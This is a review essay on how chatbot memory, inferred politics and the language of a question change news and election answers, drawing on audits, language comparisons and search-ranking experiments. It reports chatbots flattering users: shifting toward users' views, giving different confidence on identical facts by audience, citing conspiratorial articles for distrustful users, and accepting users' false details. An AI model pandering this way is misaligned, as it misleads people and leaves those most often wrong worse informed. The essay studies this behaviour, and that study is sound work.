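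The companies' models gave the preferred publisher more prominence in different ways. Claude cited most of the ten available articles even without the memory, so the memory mainly moved the publisher up the list. The GPT models cited only about three articles, so the memory often added a publisher they would otherwise have left out. For GPT-6 Luna, the share of answers that cited a preferred right-leaning publisher among the first three rose from 8% to 58%. Without the memory, a reader would probably still have seen a link to the publisher somewhere in Claude's answer, but probably not in Luna's.

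Less direct facts had smaller effects. On Hagar's scale from −1 to +1, the Republican memory moved citations 0.125 to the right, while a Democratic one moved them 0.035 to the left, a shift that could be due to chance. The citations already leaned left, so they may have had less room to move in that direction. Hagar also tried two occupations, college professor and real estate broker, which in the US are strongly associated with Democrats and Republicans respectively. Both moved the average slightly left, but neither shift was significant. These models responded much more to what the memory stated than to what they might have guessed from it.

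The memory with the most worrying effect described a user who distrusts the mainstream media. Each set of search results included one article with a false claim or a conspiracy theory, and this memory raised the share of answers that cited that article by 6.3 percentage points.

That average hides a large difference between companies. The three OpenAI models never cited these articles. There were 50 answers per model with each memory, so the published percentages imply the following counts for the others:

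| Answers citing the false or conspiratorial article, out of 50 | No memory | Distrusts the media |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 12 | 27 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 3 | 10 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 13 | 10 |

Opus accounts for 15 of the 19 extra citations, and it is the only model whose change was statistically significant by itself. Opus may have cited some articles to correct them, which could be more useful to a suspicious reader than leaving them out, but the answer still gives that reader links to them.

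The memory described the user as both distrusting the media and developing a theory about problems with the integrity of the midterm election. A model could reasonably infer from the latter that the user wanted material about such theories. The experiment can't separate the effect of the distrust from that of the theory.

Hagar's set-up gives the model the memory every time, whereas a real product first has to save it. Karadal and Keküllüoğlu (2025), in *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?*, tried to give new ChatGPT accounts a political history. They typed statements such as "I support DEI programs" (diversity, equity and inclusion) up to ten times, and ChatGPT saved none of them. It began saving political views only after they had discussed the subject at some length. It saved the first, on abortion, after eight messages. On the Republican account, it saved nothing after 11 messages in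 favour of gun rights.

Once the accounts had a history, the researchers asked GPT-4o eight questions on other subjects. The words "economy" and "local" appeared more often in the Republican account's answers, and "democracy" and "global" appeared more often in the Democratic account's. Answers from an account with no political history were closest to those given to the Democratic persona when its views came from written instructions. This was a small test, with one account for each persona's memory, and it is mainly useful for showing how difficult the memories were to create.

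### Views revealed in conversation

People also reveal their politics while talking. In *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, simulated users expressed their views over seven messages and then asked the chatbot to place them on a political scale from 0 to 10. On the topics with five levels of opinion, all the chatbots put the users in the correct order. So these chatbots can recognise a user's politics from a short conversation, though they won't necessarily answer differently as a result.

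Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues (2026), in *AI Pandering*, tested whether chatbots act on what they infer about users. They had language models play users with various political views and talk to ChatGPT and Grok about immigration, election integrity and vaccine safety. The simulated users never stated their ideology. *AI Pandering* reports that in 60–90% of conversations the chatbot moved towards the view the user had started with. The chatbots also recommended different news sources to users with different politics and expressed different degrees of confidence in identical facts.

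The effect appeared quickly and was strongest for users with extreme views. In some conversations, the chatbot even encouraged the user to take real-world action.

If a chatbot's position drifted at random, it would move towards the user in about half of all conversations, so a range of 60–90% runs from a modest effect to a very large one. The share also measures only the direction of the movement, not its size. A chatbot that became slightly warmer towards the user's argument in nine conversations out of ten would get the same 90% as one that abandoned its position in those nine.

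The difference in confidence is more serious than the difference in sources. Two people can sensibly want different newspapers, but the evidence on whether a vaccine is safe doesn't depend on who asks. If a chatbot gives one person a confident answer and another a doubtful one, at least one of them is getting a worse account of the evidence.

### How sycophancy can make answers unequal

This behaviour is a form of sycophancy, and memory seems to strengthen it. *OP-Bench* (2026), a set of tests for chatbots with memory, reports that models deferred to users and agreed with them more when they could use memories of them. This happened with users of many backgrounds and interests. However, the models in that test were instructed to act as the user's friend, which probably encouraged the sycophancy.

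A chatbot can be equally sycophantic towards everyone and still leave some groups worse informed than others. Suppose two groups each ask a chatbot the same 100 questions on public affairs, and group A starts with 40 wrong beliefs and group B with 60. If the chatbot corrects 90% of the wrong beliefs in both groups, A is left with 4 and B with 6.

If the chatbot agrees with a user in a fifth of the cases where it would have corrected them, it corrects only 72% of wrong beliefs, leaving A with 11.2 and B with 16.8. The difference between the groups grows from 2 wrong beliefs to 5.6, although the chatbot treats both in the same way. Agreeing with users does little harm when they are right, so it does the most harm to those who are most often wrong.

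This mechanism can work without information about anyone's education or party. An auditor who checked only whether the chatbot agreed equally often with each group would miss it. To detect it, the auditor would have to give the simulated users some mistaken beliefs and measure how often the chatbot corrected them.

### Testing the accounts of 160 people

The Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) describes the Princeton test. Between 31 October and 3 November 2026, the researchers recruited 160 ChatGPT users in Texas, Ohio, Michigan, Iowa and Maine, five states with competitive Senate races. The participants reported their politics and demographics in a survey that the researchers never shared with ChatGPT. They then installed a browser extension that sent political questions through their own accounts.

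The questions covered candidates' positions, voting advice, local election news and the current administration. One was "How have the tariffs affected the country?" The extension sent each question four times in the same words, twice with ChatGPT's memory on and twice with it off, so each participant's answers could be compared between the two settings.

Two models from different companies, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1, rated the slant of each answer from −3 (favours the Democratic side) to +3 (favours the Republican side). They received all four answers together, in random order, with no indication of which ones had used memory. If either model rates everything slightly too far to the left, subtracting one answer's score from another's largely removes that error.

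The two answers in each setting supplied the noise baseline. The researchers calculated

memory effect = average gap between an answer with memory and one without − average gap between two answers in the same setting

Suppose a participant's two answers without memory score −1 and −0.5, and the two with memory score 0 and +0.5. The four possible pairs of one answer with memory and one without have gaps of 1, 0.5, 1.5 and 1, which average 1. The two answers within each setting differ by 0.5. The memory effect is therefore 1 − 0.5, or 0.5 points.

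In the real data, the gap was 0.12 standard deviations larger than the baseline, or roughly 0.1 points on the judges' seven-point scale. A difference that large would arise by chance less than once in a thousand times. The average effect would be about the same if memory left nine answers in ten unchanged and made the tenth differ by one extra point.

This measure counts movement in either direction. Memory might push one answer to the right because the user owns a business and another to the left because the same user has a chronic illness. The researchers compared the average scores with and without memory to find out whether the movement favoured the user's party. In the invented example, the average rises from −0.75 to +0.25, a one-point shift towards the user's side if the user is a Republican and away from it if the user is a Democrat.

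On average, answers moved 0.10 standard deviations towards the user's side. The evidence for this is weaker than for the larger gap, since chance alone could produce such a shift up to about one time in twenty. The shift is about 0.08 points by the project's own conversion. If answers to Democrats and Republicans each moved by that amount in opposite directions, memory would create a difference of about 0.17 points between them on a scale six points wide.

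The Algorithms+Elections Project sums up the first result as more partisan slant in personalised answers, but one of its examples shows why a larger gap need not mean more slant. A Republican in Ohio who cared most about the price of prescription drugs asked whom to vote for. The answer scored −1.5 without memory and 0 with it, so it moved towards the user's party by becoming neutral. In the other example, the user was a Democrat in Michigan who cared most about protecting democracy. The answer scored 0 without memory and −3 with memory, when it recommended the Democratic candidate.

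If ChatGPT leans left by default, memory may often make its answers more balanced for Republicans and less balanced for Democrats, even if the average shift towards each user's side is the same size for both groups. The published averages combine the two parties, so they don't show whether this happened.

The judges found open recommendations in only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice, both with memory on. Since the design splits the answers equally, that is 2 of 288 with memory and none of 288 without. Both would fall in the memory half by chance about a quarter of the time, so this is no evidence that memory causes them.

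The researchers found no substantial differences in sources or tone, and attribute the slant mostly to what the answers emphasised. In *What does ChatGPT say about the election?*, Tameez (2026) quotes their findings that answers with memory were 3% shorter and cited government websites slightly less often. The slant changed most on questions about the news.

The project's results are preliminary and may change. People who let researchers send questions through their accounts may also differ from other users, for instance by having less private histories. Even with memory off, the model may still receive a user's full name, approximate location and patterns of use, so the audit measures what memory adds to an answer that may already be slightly personalized.

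### Why the simulated effects are larger

Some of the contrast comes from the units. "60–90% of conversations" sounds enormous beside "0.10 standard deviations", but the first is a frequency and the second is a distance. Hagar's party memories allow a somewhat fairer comparison. The average of the Republican and Democratic shifts is 0.08 on a scale two points wide, or 4% of its width. The shift in the Princeton audit is also about 0.08 points, but on a scale six points wide, which makes it 1.4%. The simulated effect is then about three times as large, not hundreds of times. (Even this is rough, because Hagar scored the publishers an answer cited and the Princeton judges scored its text.)

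The amount of relevant information probably explains much of the remaining difference. Hagar's model received one fact just before the question, and Poole-Dayan's models received a whole biography. A real user's ChatGPT memory may hold unrelated details, such as a peanut allergy or questions about a boiler. It may contain nothing about the user's politics, or it may contain political information that ChatGPT doesn't use for that question.

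An average over real accounts includes people who never revealed their politics to the chatbot, so it can understate the effect on those who did. If only a quarter of the participants had revealed their politics and memory had no effect on the rest, an average shift of 0.10 standard deviations would mean a shift of 0.40 among that quarter. The researchers could check this by comparing accounts with and without political conversations, if participants agreed to share that information.

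Simulated users are also more extreme than most people. *AI Pandering* found the strongest effects for extreme personas, and Alexei and Jimmy are closer to caricatures than to typical users. Real people hold mixed opinions. Someone may oppose gun control, support abortion rights and mostly use ChatGPT for help with spreadsheets, which leaves no obvious political side for its answers to favor.

The length of the exchange also matters, and the Princeton figure may be too low because the extension sent short, neutral questions written by political scientists. In *AI Pandering*, the user kept expressing views in the same conversation, so the model had those views as context when it replied. Real users also argue, complain and ask loaded questions. A person who types "why are the tariffs ruining us?" will get a different answer from the standard one even with memory off. The audit held the wording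 constant to isolate the effect of memory, so it left out what may be a larger source of differences between users.

The experiments with simulated users show what chatbots can do when they have strong, clear information about a person, and the Princeton audit estimates the effect of memory on the answers one group of people got to standard questions. A good estimate of the whole difference between the answers two real users get would require asking each user's own questions, in their own words, many times.

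The two kinds of study also measured different inequalities. The Princeton results cover political slant but not accuracy. Poole-Dayan and colleagues measured accuracy by education and language, which matters more for the knowledge gap, but they tested older models and used invented people. The Princeton project collected its participants' demographics, so its data might allow a comparison of answers by education as well as by party.

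### When tailoring is a service

People often want different answers because their needs differ. A voter in Maine needs Maine's rules for postal voting. A farmer who asks about tariffs may care more about the price of soya beans than about steel jobs, and someone who reads slowly may want shorter sentences.

Voting advice depends on the user's views even more. The Princeton question that began "I care most about my cost of living" needed an answer built around that priority, and one that ignored it would be useless. The voter profiles in the Japanese study similarly required a party that matched an opinion. But past support for a party is different, because it may predict the user's decision without being a reason for it, and a voter who asks for advice may be trying to reconsider.

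*Tailored to you* (2026), a study of the effects of personalisation over time, instructed its chatbot to use a personal detail only if it was clearly relevant to the question and the user's likely goal. For example, if a mathematics graduate who is also a practising Buddhist asks for career advice, the degree is more relevant than the religion.

Relevance alone is not enough to justify tailoring an answer to a detail about the user, though. A user's party is relevant to a question about the election because it predicts which answer the user will like. A better test is whether the detail changes what would help the user or only what would please them. By that test, the farmer's answer should mention soya beans, but an answer should not express more confidence in a false claim because the user already believes it.

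The same detail about a user can be useful in one answer and harmful in another. Someone who likes a particular newspaper would probably be glad to see it cited in an account of a rally. But if they ask whether election fraud is likely, favoring that newspaper could leave out evidence that would change their mind. A chatbot that knows a user had little schooling should avoid jargon but still answer the question. Claude's reply to Alexei, "Bar graph is right answer", was correct but insulting because it imitated his English.

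Cen and colleagues describe a trade-off between responding helpfully to the user and staying neutral about the election. One way to ease it is to give everyone the same facts and main arguments and tailor the rest. The farmer and the steelworker would both learn how much revenue the tariffs raised, what they cost households and how many jobs they protected, then each would get a paragraph about their own industry. The answer would be longer, and somebody would have to choose the common part, which would be difficult to balance.

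People can also judge tailoring more easily when they know about it. If a chatbot says "Since you run an import business, here is how the tariffs affect importers", the reader can ask for the wider picture. *Tailored to you* instructed the chatbot to personalise its content, tone and suggestions without stating what it knew about the user. That may make a conversation about careers smoother, but on a contested issue, readers can't tell which parts of an answer everyone gets and which parts the chatbot chose for them. They can turn memory off and ask again, but two answers aren't enough to separate the effect of memory from ordinary variation.

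## Differences between languages and countries

Users can turn off a chatbot's memory, but they still have to write in some language, and the language affects which pages the system finds and which parts of its training text it draws on. Suppose two people ask about the same American tariff, one in English and one in Hindi. If only the Hindi answer gives an outdated rate, the answers differ in quality. If both are accurate and complete, but the English one starts with American shoppers and the Hindi one with Indian exporters, they differ only in viewpoint.

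A gap in quality leaves one group worse informed, but a difference in viewpoint may match what each group wants to know. In a dispute between two countries, though, a difference in viewpoint could also keep each public from hearing the other country's case.

### Same-day news in six languages

Mirac Suzgun and colleagues measured quality in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*. Every day from 9 to 22 February 2026, they collected new articles from six BBC services: US & Canada, Afrique (in French), Arabic, Hindi, Russian and Turkish. Local journalists write for each service, so the articles are not translations of one another. Gemini 3 Flash turned the articles into 25 multiple-choice questions per service per day, each with five options and in the language of the article. Six models answered all 2,100 questions with web search on, giving 12,600 answers.

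In Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026), the models' average accuracy was 88.1%, ranging from 69.0% for GPT-4o-mini to 95.6% for Gemini 3 Flash. Every model did worst in Hindi, where average accuracy was 79.3%, compared with 88.9% to 91.3% in the other five languages. The five stronger models got about 16% of the Hindi questions wrong, compared with 5–8% of the questions in other languages.

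Arabic, French, Russian and Turkish all came within 2.4 percentage points of English, so these models can do nearly as well in some other languages. Part of the Hindi gap arose because BBC Hindi published more local, transport and education stories, which the models did worse on in any language. Comparing questions on the same topic made the gap smaller but didn't close it.

Real users probably get less accurate answers than these scores suggest, because their questions don't come with five answer options. When Suzgun and colleagues removed the options for one day's questions in April, average accuracy fell from 87% to about 71%.

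### How an answer in Hindi can rest on English pages

One question was about the share of the world's merchant sailors who come from India. The figure was 7% in the BBC's Hindi article but 10% in one model's answer.

A system first turns a Hindi question into search queries, which need not be in Hindi. ChatGPT often searched only in English when Jiang and colleagues asked it questions in Chinese. The search engine then ranks the pages it finds, and an English page on the same subject may rank above the Hindi article. In this case, the search led to an English-language shipping site that gave a figure of 10–12%, which the model used in its Hindi answer. A reader of the fluent Hindi answer would have little reason to suspect that the figure came from an English page about a different period or a differently defined group of sailors.

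The 7% and 10% figures could both be true, but the study counted 10% as wrong because the question came from the article that said 7%. Substituting English pages does more harm when the question is about an accident in a village or a remark by a local official, because those pages may not mention it at all.

Three language models sorted the study's 1,497 wrong answers by cause. In 38.8%, the tested model had found nothing relevant enough, and in 32.7% it had found a page on the right subject with different details. Together, these retrieval failures caused 71.5% of the errors, while misreading the correct page caused only 3.3%. Retrieval probably failed more often because the questions were about events a few hours old. The models could not have learned the answers in training, and perhaps only a handful of pages contained them. Once a model had the right page, it could easily copy a date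 or a number from it.

The classification is rough, since the three judges all agreed on only 54.5% of the errors. Retrieval also depends on the model, because the model writes the queries and chooses among the results.

A test with search turned off gives better evidence that the Hindi gap comes from retrieval, because most of the gap appeared only when the models could search. Without search, they got 51–61% of the US & Canada questions right, partly by guessing, and their scores in Hindi were also near 60%. Search raised GPT-5's accuracy by 31 points on the US & Canada questions but by only 15 on the Hindi ones.

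Reliance on English sources can't by itself explain the Hindi gap. English Wikipedia was also among the three most-cited sites for Arabic, Russian and Turkish questions, which the models answered about as well as English ones. Nor do the citation rankings establish that most citations for Hindi questions went to English pages. The models cited English Wikipedia more than any Hindi outlet, but it received only 3.1% of citations, compared with 2.2% for *Aaj Tak*, the most-cited outlet that publishes mainly in Hindi. Suzgun and colleagues suggest that search engines index pages in Devanagari, the Hindi script, less thoroughly and handle the different spellings of Hindi names badly.

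Grok's citations fit that explanation. The BBC tells AI crawlers not to access its site, and the Claude and GPT models almost never cited it. Grok cited it the most, but only about twice a day for the Hindi service, compared with 8 or 9 times a day for each of the other five. It seems to have had trouble finding the BBC's Hindi pages.

All the queries came from servers in the United States, which may have caused English pages to be ranked higher. Someone searching from Delhi might get better answers, and repeating the test from India would show whether they are better and by how much.

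### Questions that contain a mistake

People often misremember the news they ask about. In a separate test over four days, the researchers changed one detail in each of 100 English questions from the US & Canada service. One article reported a research group's estimate that the White House had started or completed 53% of the policies in Project 2025, a conservative plan for government. The altered question attributed the estimate to the Heritage Foundation instead.

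Four models that had scored 88–96% on ordinary questions did far worse on the altered ones. There were six answer options, including one for "not enough information", so random guessing would have scored about 17%.

| Model | Correct answers to altered questions | False details noticed |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 70% | 59% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 55% | 80% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 46% | 78% |
| GPT-5 | 19% | 36% |

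GPT-5 accepted the false detail 64% of the time. Claude usually detected it but often still chose a wrong option. Grok's searches often found the correct facts even when Grok had not detected the false detail.

The multiple-choice format may make the models look somewhat worse than they are in conversation, because it leaves no room to reply, as a helpful person would, that the figure is 53% but another group produced it. Still, as with sycophancy, a chatbot that builds on users' mistakes most harms the users who are most often wrong. The test was only in English, so it doesn't show whether Hindi speakers would fare even worse.

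### Voting rules in English and Spanish

Voters need to know the deadlines and exceptions as well as the basic rules. In *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026) of the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a non-profit research organisation, tested whether six models gave all of this information to Americans who asked in Spanish. In mid-June 2026, they asked the models 15 ordinary questions about voting in each of ten states, in English and Spanish, with search turned on. Analysts compared the answers with ones they had compiled from official sources.

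Overall, 71% of the English answers were accurate and complete, compared with 55% of the Spanish ones.

| Model | English | Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 89% | 82% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 84% | under 64% |
| Grok 4.3 | 66% | about 56% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64% | about 50% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 64% | 40% |
| Meta's Muse Spark | 61% | 38% |

A Spanish speaker using GPT-5.5 was more likely to get a full answer than an English speaker using any of the bottom four models. The choice of chatbot therefore mattered more than the language, although few voters would know which to choose.

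The researchers asked each question only once per model and language, so they couldn't measure how much scores vary between runs. GPT-5.5's fall of 7 points amounts to about 11 answers out of 150, and it might be smaller in a second run. The overall gap is much more reliable because all six models did worse in Spanish. If each model were equally likely to do better or worse, that would happen only once in 64 times. The ten states were also hard cases, chosen partly because their rules had recently changed or were in dispute.

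Omissions account for about 64% of the fall. The Spanish answers were as long as the English ones and usually got the main point right, but they more often left out something the voter needed, such as a deadline or the option of casting a provisional ballot without identification. Outdated or false answers were also more common in Spanish, at 18% compared with 12% in English. On the simple question of whether a person can vote by mail in a given state, 77% of the English answers were complete, compared with 42% of the Spanish ones.

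The models cited much the same mix of sources in both languages, so English pages crowding out Spanish ones can't easily explain this gap. Literal translation caused some of the problems, for example by confusing polling places with county election offices. Some models may also have answered without searching. Only a third of the answers without citations were complete, and fewer than one in ten of those in Spanish were.

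The language gap almost disappeared when the questions contained a false or misleading claim about elections, such as one about tampering with voting machines. The models refuted 91% of these claims in English and 89% in Spanish. GPT-5 did far worse on altered news questions, but those errors are probably harder to catch, because fact-checkers have written about election fraud for years, while nobody publishes a correction to a detail that a user has just misremembered. The Spanish refutations were less useful, since 69% directed the reader to an official source, compared with 81% in English.

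### Poorer countries and smaller languages

A question in English can also get a poor answer if it is about a country that few searchable news sites cover. Jaidka and Furniturewala, in *Chatbot-guided Search delivers Low-Relevance News and can exacerbate Gender Gaps*, compared the articles that GPT-4o and Google News found for political queries about different countries. Both returned less relevant news for low-income countries. *The News with ChatGPT*, apparently an earlier version of the study, covers 592,008 articles and more than 80,000 queries about eleven countries, and reports that GPT-4o's articles were significantly less relevant than Google's.

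The two systems also tended to fail on the same queries. Their relevance scores had a moderate correlation of 0.32, which suggests that some of the chatbot's gaps came from ordinary search. National income isn't the only cause, since both systems found almost nothing relevant about Singapore, one of the richest countries in the world, or about Panama.

Programs could not access ChatGPT's own search at the time, so for the comparison the researchers simulated it by connecting GPT-4o to a news database called NewsAPI. They tested this substitute on about 80 American queries, and it found about the same share of credible sources as ChatGPT but more articles from outlets with a known political lean. Because the test used only American queries, it can't show how well the substitute imitated ChatGPT for poorer countries.

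When a country shares its language with a much larger one, chatbots may show its users few local sources. The trade publication HR Leader describes a test in which a researcher named Koskie posed as an Australian user and tried seven news prompts that Microsoft's Copilot had suggested. About a fifth of the responses featured Australian media, and three of the prompts produced no Australian sources. Seven prompts are very few, but the result is plausible because American sites have far more pages in English. *Using LLMs for News*, by BhanuSree, Saidivya and colleagues, reports a similar pattern in 972 answers from ChatGPT, Perplexity and Gemini. The researchers made their location appear to be in 18 countries, and the systems favoured accounts from the Global North even when the prompts appeared to come from the Southern Hemisphere.

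Some languages have millions of speakers but little text online. Cantonese and Bavarian each have more than 10 million speakers, yet Cantonese Wikipedia has a tenth as many pages as the Mandarin edition, and Bavarian Wikipedia has about a hundredth as many as the German one. In *Information Asymmetry Across Language Varieties*, Pei, Peng and colleagues (2026) looked for facts that were in the opening section of a Cantonese or Bavarian article but not in that of its Mandarin or German counterpart. They wrote 472 questions about these facts, in Mandarin or German, and tested six open-weight models (ones anyone can download) on them without web search.

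| Text supplied with the question | Correct, facts from Cantonese pages | Correct, facts from Bavarian pages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8–20% | 12–24% |
| Opening of the Mandarin or German article | 10–33% | 12–27% |
| Opening of the Cantonese or Bavarian article | 69–89% | 60–81% |

One question was where the *Hiatamadl*, a folk dance, gets its name. The Bavarian article traces it to a song. Qwen2.5-72B, one of the strongest models, answered correctly when given the article, but without it invented an origin in the dialect spoken around Vienna.

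As with Hindi, the models could mostly read the language but didn't have the right text. Their low scores without text are harder to interpret, because obscure facts are difficult in every language and the study had no matching questions about facts found only in the Mandarin or German articles. Pei and colleagues also selected the rare pages where the smaller edition has more information. After a first filter for length, over half of the Bavarian articles they inspected were close to direct translations from German, so someone who can't get answers from Bavarian Wikipedia usually misses very little. The information they do miss is varied, since fewer than half of the selected articles were about the local region and the rest covered subjects such as Japanese footballers and the Doppler effect.

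### Does a model's political lean change with the language?

A model might also take different political positions in two languages, even when its answers are equally good in both. *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Levy Yeyati, Ciappa and Onofri, 2026) gave five models the Political Compass Test in English, Spanish and French, four times in each language. The table shows the models' average economic scores, where −10 is furthest left.

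| Model | English | Spanish | French |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | −5.7 | −3.5 | −0.9 |
| GPT-4o | −5.7 | −5.7 | −6.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | −5.7 | −5.8 | −7.4 |
| Qwen-2.5 | −6.3 | −6.3 | −6.0 |
| Mistral Large | −4.9 | −6.6 | −6.2 |

Every model stayed on the economic left in all three languages, and all but GPT-3.5 in French stayed on the libertarian side of the social scale. But the models' order changed between languages. Mistral Large was the least left-wing of the five in English and the most left-wing in Spanish. Four or five of the ten possible pairs of models swapped places between English and another language, depending on the language and the scale, although some of those pairs were almost tied to begin with.

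No language shifted all the models in the same direction. French moved GPT-3.5 to the right and GPT-5.2 to the left. GPT-5.2's shift of 1.7 points is smaller than it looks. Under the scoring formula that Debevc and colleagues reconstructed, completely reversing one or two of the 18 answers would produce it on average.

Levy Yeyati and colleagues then checked whether the official translations had caused the differences. New machine translations gave nearly the same pattern, but rewording the statements had a larger effect. It removed GPT-3.5's rightward shift in Spanish and, in English alone, moved four models' economic scores by 0.9 to 2.5 points. A second political test also produced differences between languages, but not the same ones. An auditor therefore can't assume that a score from an English questionnaire holds in Spanish, or conclude from these results that a particular chatbot is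 more left-wing in Spanish.

*Do Political Opinions Transfer Between Western Languages?* (Weeber, Ceron and Padó, 2025) found very little difference between languages. The study put 239 statements from European voting advice tools to 15 models in English, French, German, Italian and Spanish, and kept only the six models whose answers stayed reasonably consistent when the wording changed. Across these models, the overall political lean didn't differ significantly. The clearest exception was environmental protection, which the models favoured more in German, Italian and Spanish than in English.

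They also trained two models on English party manifestos, making one copy of each more left-wing and another more right-wing. The models' answers shifted almost equally in all five languages, so these models don't seem to store a separate set of opinions for each language.

The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest. If language moves one model left and another right, the average across models will barely change. Weeber and colleagues also removed the models most sensitive to wording, which may be the ones most sensitive to language. But they kept GPT-3.5, which moved furthest in the other study, so the choice of questionnaire must matter too. The Swiss ballot results are compatible with differences between models, since some models were far more consistent across languages than others.

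### Disputes between countries

The political differences may be larger when two languages belong to opposing sides. Alali, Maasfeh and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models*, asked nine models about 24 issues, many of them international disputes. Seven were between countries with different languages, and the researchers asked about these in both languages. The model changed sides in 36.7% of cases. GPT-4o-mini, for example, sided with Greece on the Aegean islands when asked in Greek and with Turkey when asked in Turkish. Two models couldn't answer the translated questions, so the 36.7% is probably 18 of 49 cases.

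Alali and colleagues think the differences come from the training text, because Greek pages mostly present the Greek position and Turkish pages the Turkish one. That would also explain why Weeber and colleagues found so little difference between languages. German and Spanish texts may describe the welfare state in similar terms, whereas Greek and Turkish texts are likely to differ on who owns an island.

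The 36.7% figure should be treated with some caution because every model also changed sides on at least one issue when the researchers reworded a question in English, and they didn't repeat identical questions to measure how often answers changed by chance. Machine translation also introduced errors. For example, an English question about which side is justified in the war in Ukraine became, in Russian, roughly a question about which side "came forward" in the conflict. The prompts also often named two sides to choose between, while a chatbot might describe both claims in response to an open question.

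The company behind a model can matter as much as the language. In English, DeepSeek's answers supported the Chinese government on all five questions about China, while answers from the four OpenAI models opposed it on all five.

A reader in Athens and a reader in Istanbul could each get an answer with no false statements and still come away sure that the law is on their side. Levy Yeyati and colleagues point out that people can't object to a difference they never see, and most users don't check what a chatbot tells people in another language. Regulators and researchers also work mainly in English, which gives companies less reason to examine answers in other languages. The study has no data on how much effort companies put into each language, so this part of the argument is untested.

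### When a weaker answer is still an improvement

A Hindi speaker may get worse answers than an English speaker and still be better off than before, depending on the subject and what they would otherwise have read.

Relying on English pages can help with foreign news. Someone in Lucknow who asks how an American tariff works may find little about it in Hindi, but a chatbot can translate a detailed English explanation within seconds. For news about Lucknow, relying on English pages replaces good local reporting with a less detailed account. A reader who already has the BBC's Hindi article gains nothing from a system that answers a fifth of the questions about such articles incorrectly.

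Worse answers in Hindi create a knowledge gap if Hindi and English speakers start out equally informed. If Hindi speakers start out knowing less and ask about as often as English speakers, the gap can narrow even though their answers are worse.

Direct evidence on what people learn from chatbots comes mostly from languages that chatbots serve well. In the UK, people learned about as much about politics from a chatbot as from searching the web themselves, according to *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (2025). This may not be true for languages in which the chatbot's own searches work badly. The comparison of GPT-4o with Google suggests that people who switched to the chatbot would have got less relevant news articles, though companies have since replaced that model.

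An incomplete answer can also be worse than none if it stops people from looking further. For example, a Spanish speaker in Arizona may be less likely to call the county election office after getting a fluent answer that omits the deadline than after getting no answer.

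## Experiments on whether selected accounts change readers' minds

Readers may ignore a slanted answer or already know better. Audits can't detect this, so researchers also run experiments that randomly assign people to see different results pages or summaries. The groups should otherwise be alike on average, so if their beliefs differ afterwards, what they read is probably the cause.

### Biased rankings and undecided voters

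In 2015 Robert Epstein and Ronald Robertson published the best-known experiments of this kind, on what they called the search engine manipulation effect. They concluded that biased rankings could shift the preferences of undecided voters by 20% or more. In *Watching the watchers*, Zweig reworks their figures and argues that the effect exists but is much smaller.

In the first study, Americans who knew little about Australian politics chose between two Australian politicians. They read a short introduction, said whom they would vote for, used a mock search engine and then voted again. Everyone could open the same 30 pages, but the search engine listed them in a different order for each of three groups. The first group's results began with pages favouring candidate A and ended with pages favouring candidate B, the second group's were in the reverse order, and the control group's alternated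 between the two kinds.

Each group in the first experiment had 34 people. Where the ranking favoured A, A's votes rose from 8 to 22. Where it favoured B, B's votes rose only from 23 to 24. Epstein and Robertson combined the two groups in a measure they called vote manipulation power:

(votes for the favoured candidates afterwards − votes before) / votes before = (46 − 31) / 31 = 48%

Zweig objects that a real search engine could favour only one of the two candidates, so adding their gains together exaggerates the engine's power. In this experiment, the favoured candidate gained 41% of one group and 3% of the other, an average of 22%.

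The objection is right about how many people changed their minds, but the measure is a better guide to the gap between two candidates. Suppose 100 undecided voters are split 50–50, and a biased ranking moves ten of them from B to A. Only 10% have changed their minds, but A now leads by 20 votes, and the formula gives 10/50, or 20%. (This works only with two candidates and a roughly even split.)

In the second, larger study, candidate A gained 25% of the group whose results favoured A, but also 6% of the control group, so some of the shift was not due to the ranking. The pages themselves may have made A look like the better candidate.

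The third study is the most realistic, because its 2,150 participants were Indian voters choosing among three real candidates just before the 2014 election. The favoured candidate gained between 2% and 4% of each group. Epstein and Robertson's measure came to 10.6%. It rose to 19.8% when they left out people who had moved away from the favoured candidate, reasoning that a search engine could learn not to show such people the biased ranking. The 80% figure that Epstein has often quoted comes from one of the many demographic groups they examined, and with enough groups, one is likely to show a big shift by chance.

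A shift of 2–4% could still decide a close election. According to Communications of the ACM, the Indian voters who knew least about the candidates were the easiest to influence.

Epstein's later experiments found large effects again. *Suppressing the Search Engine Manipulation Effect (SEME)* (Epstein, Robertson and colleagues, 2018) reports a shift of 39.0% in a replication, one of a set of experiments with 3,600 people in 39 countries. *Can biased search results change people’s opinions about anything at all?* (Epstein and Li, 2024) tested issues instead of candidates, using data from 2016 on 1,137 Americans without strong views on artificial intelligence, fracking or whether people are born gay. Biased rankings raised the number of people choosing the favoured view by 25.0%, 30.9% and 17.8% respectively. For artificial intelligence, the number rose from 124 to 155 of the 246 people who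 saw a biased ranking, a net gain of 13% of that group.

### Order, clicks and reading

*This Is Not What We Ordered* (Draws, Tintarev and colleagues, 2021) reports an independent test in which people with mild opinions saw search results on five debated topics. It found no good evidence that people adopt a view because it ranks higher. In an exploratory analysis, people instead seemed to adopt whichever view was most common among the results they examined.

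Ranking could still matter by influencing which pages people open. In *Measuring and Addressing Indexical Bias in Information Retrieval* (2024), researchers arranged results to be either as biased or as balanced as possible. The bias predicted changes of opinion only among people who clicked at least one link. This comparison is weaker than a fully randomised one because the ranking may affect who clicks.

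The first search also seems to influence readers more than later ones. In *Cognitively Biased Users Interacting with Algorithmically Biased Results in Whole-Session Search* (Wang and Liu, 2024), 1,321 people made three searches in a row on a debated topic, and most of the change in their attitudes came with the first. People who already hold strong views may react differently. In *Navigating the Thin Line* (2024), such people interacted less with biased results than with balanced ones, and 19% of participants abandoned the search.

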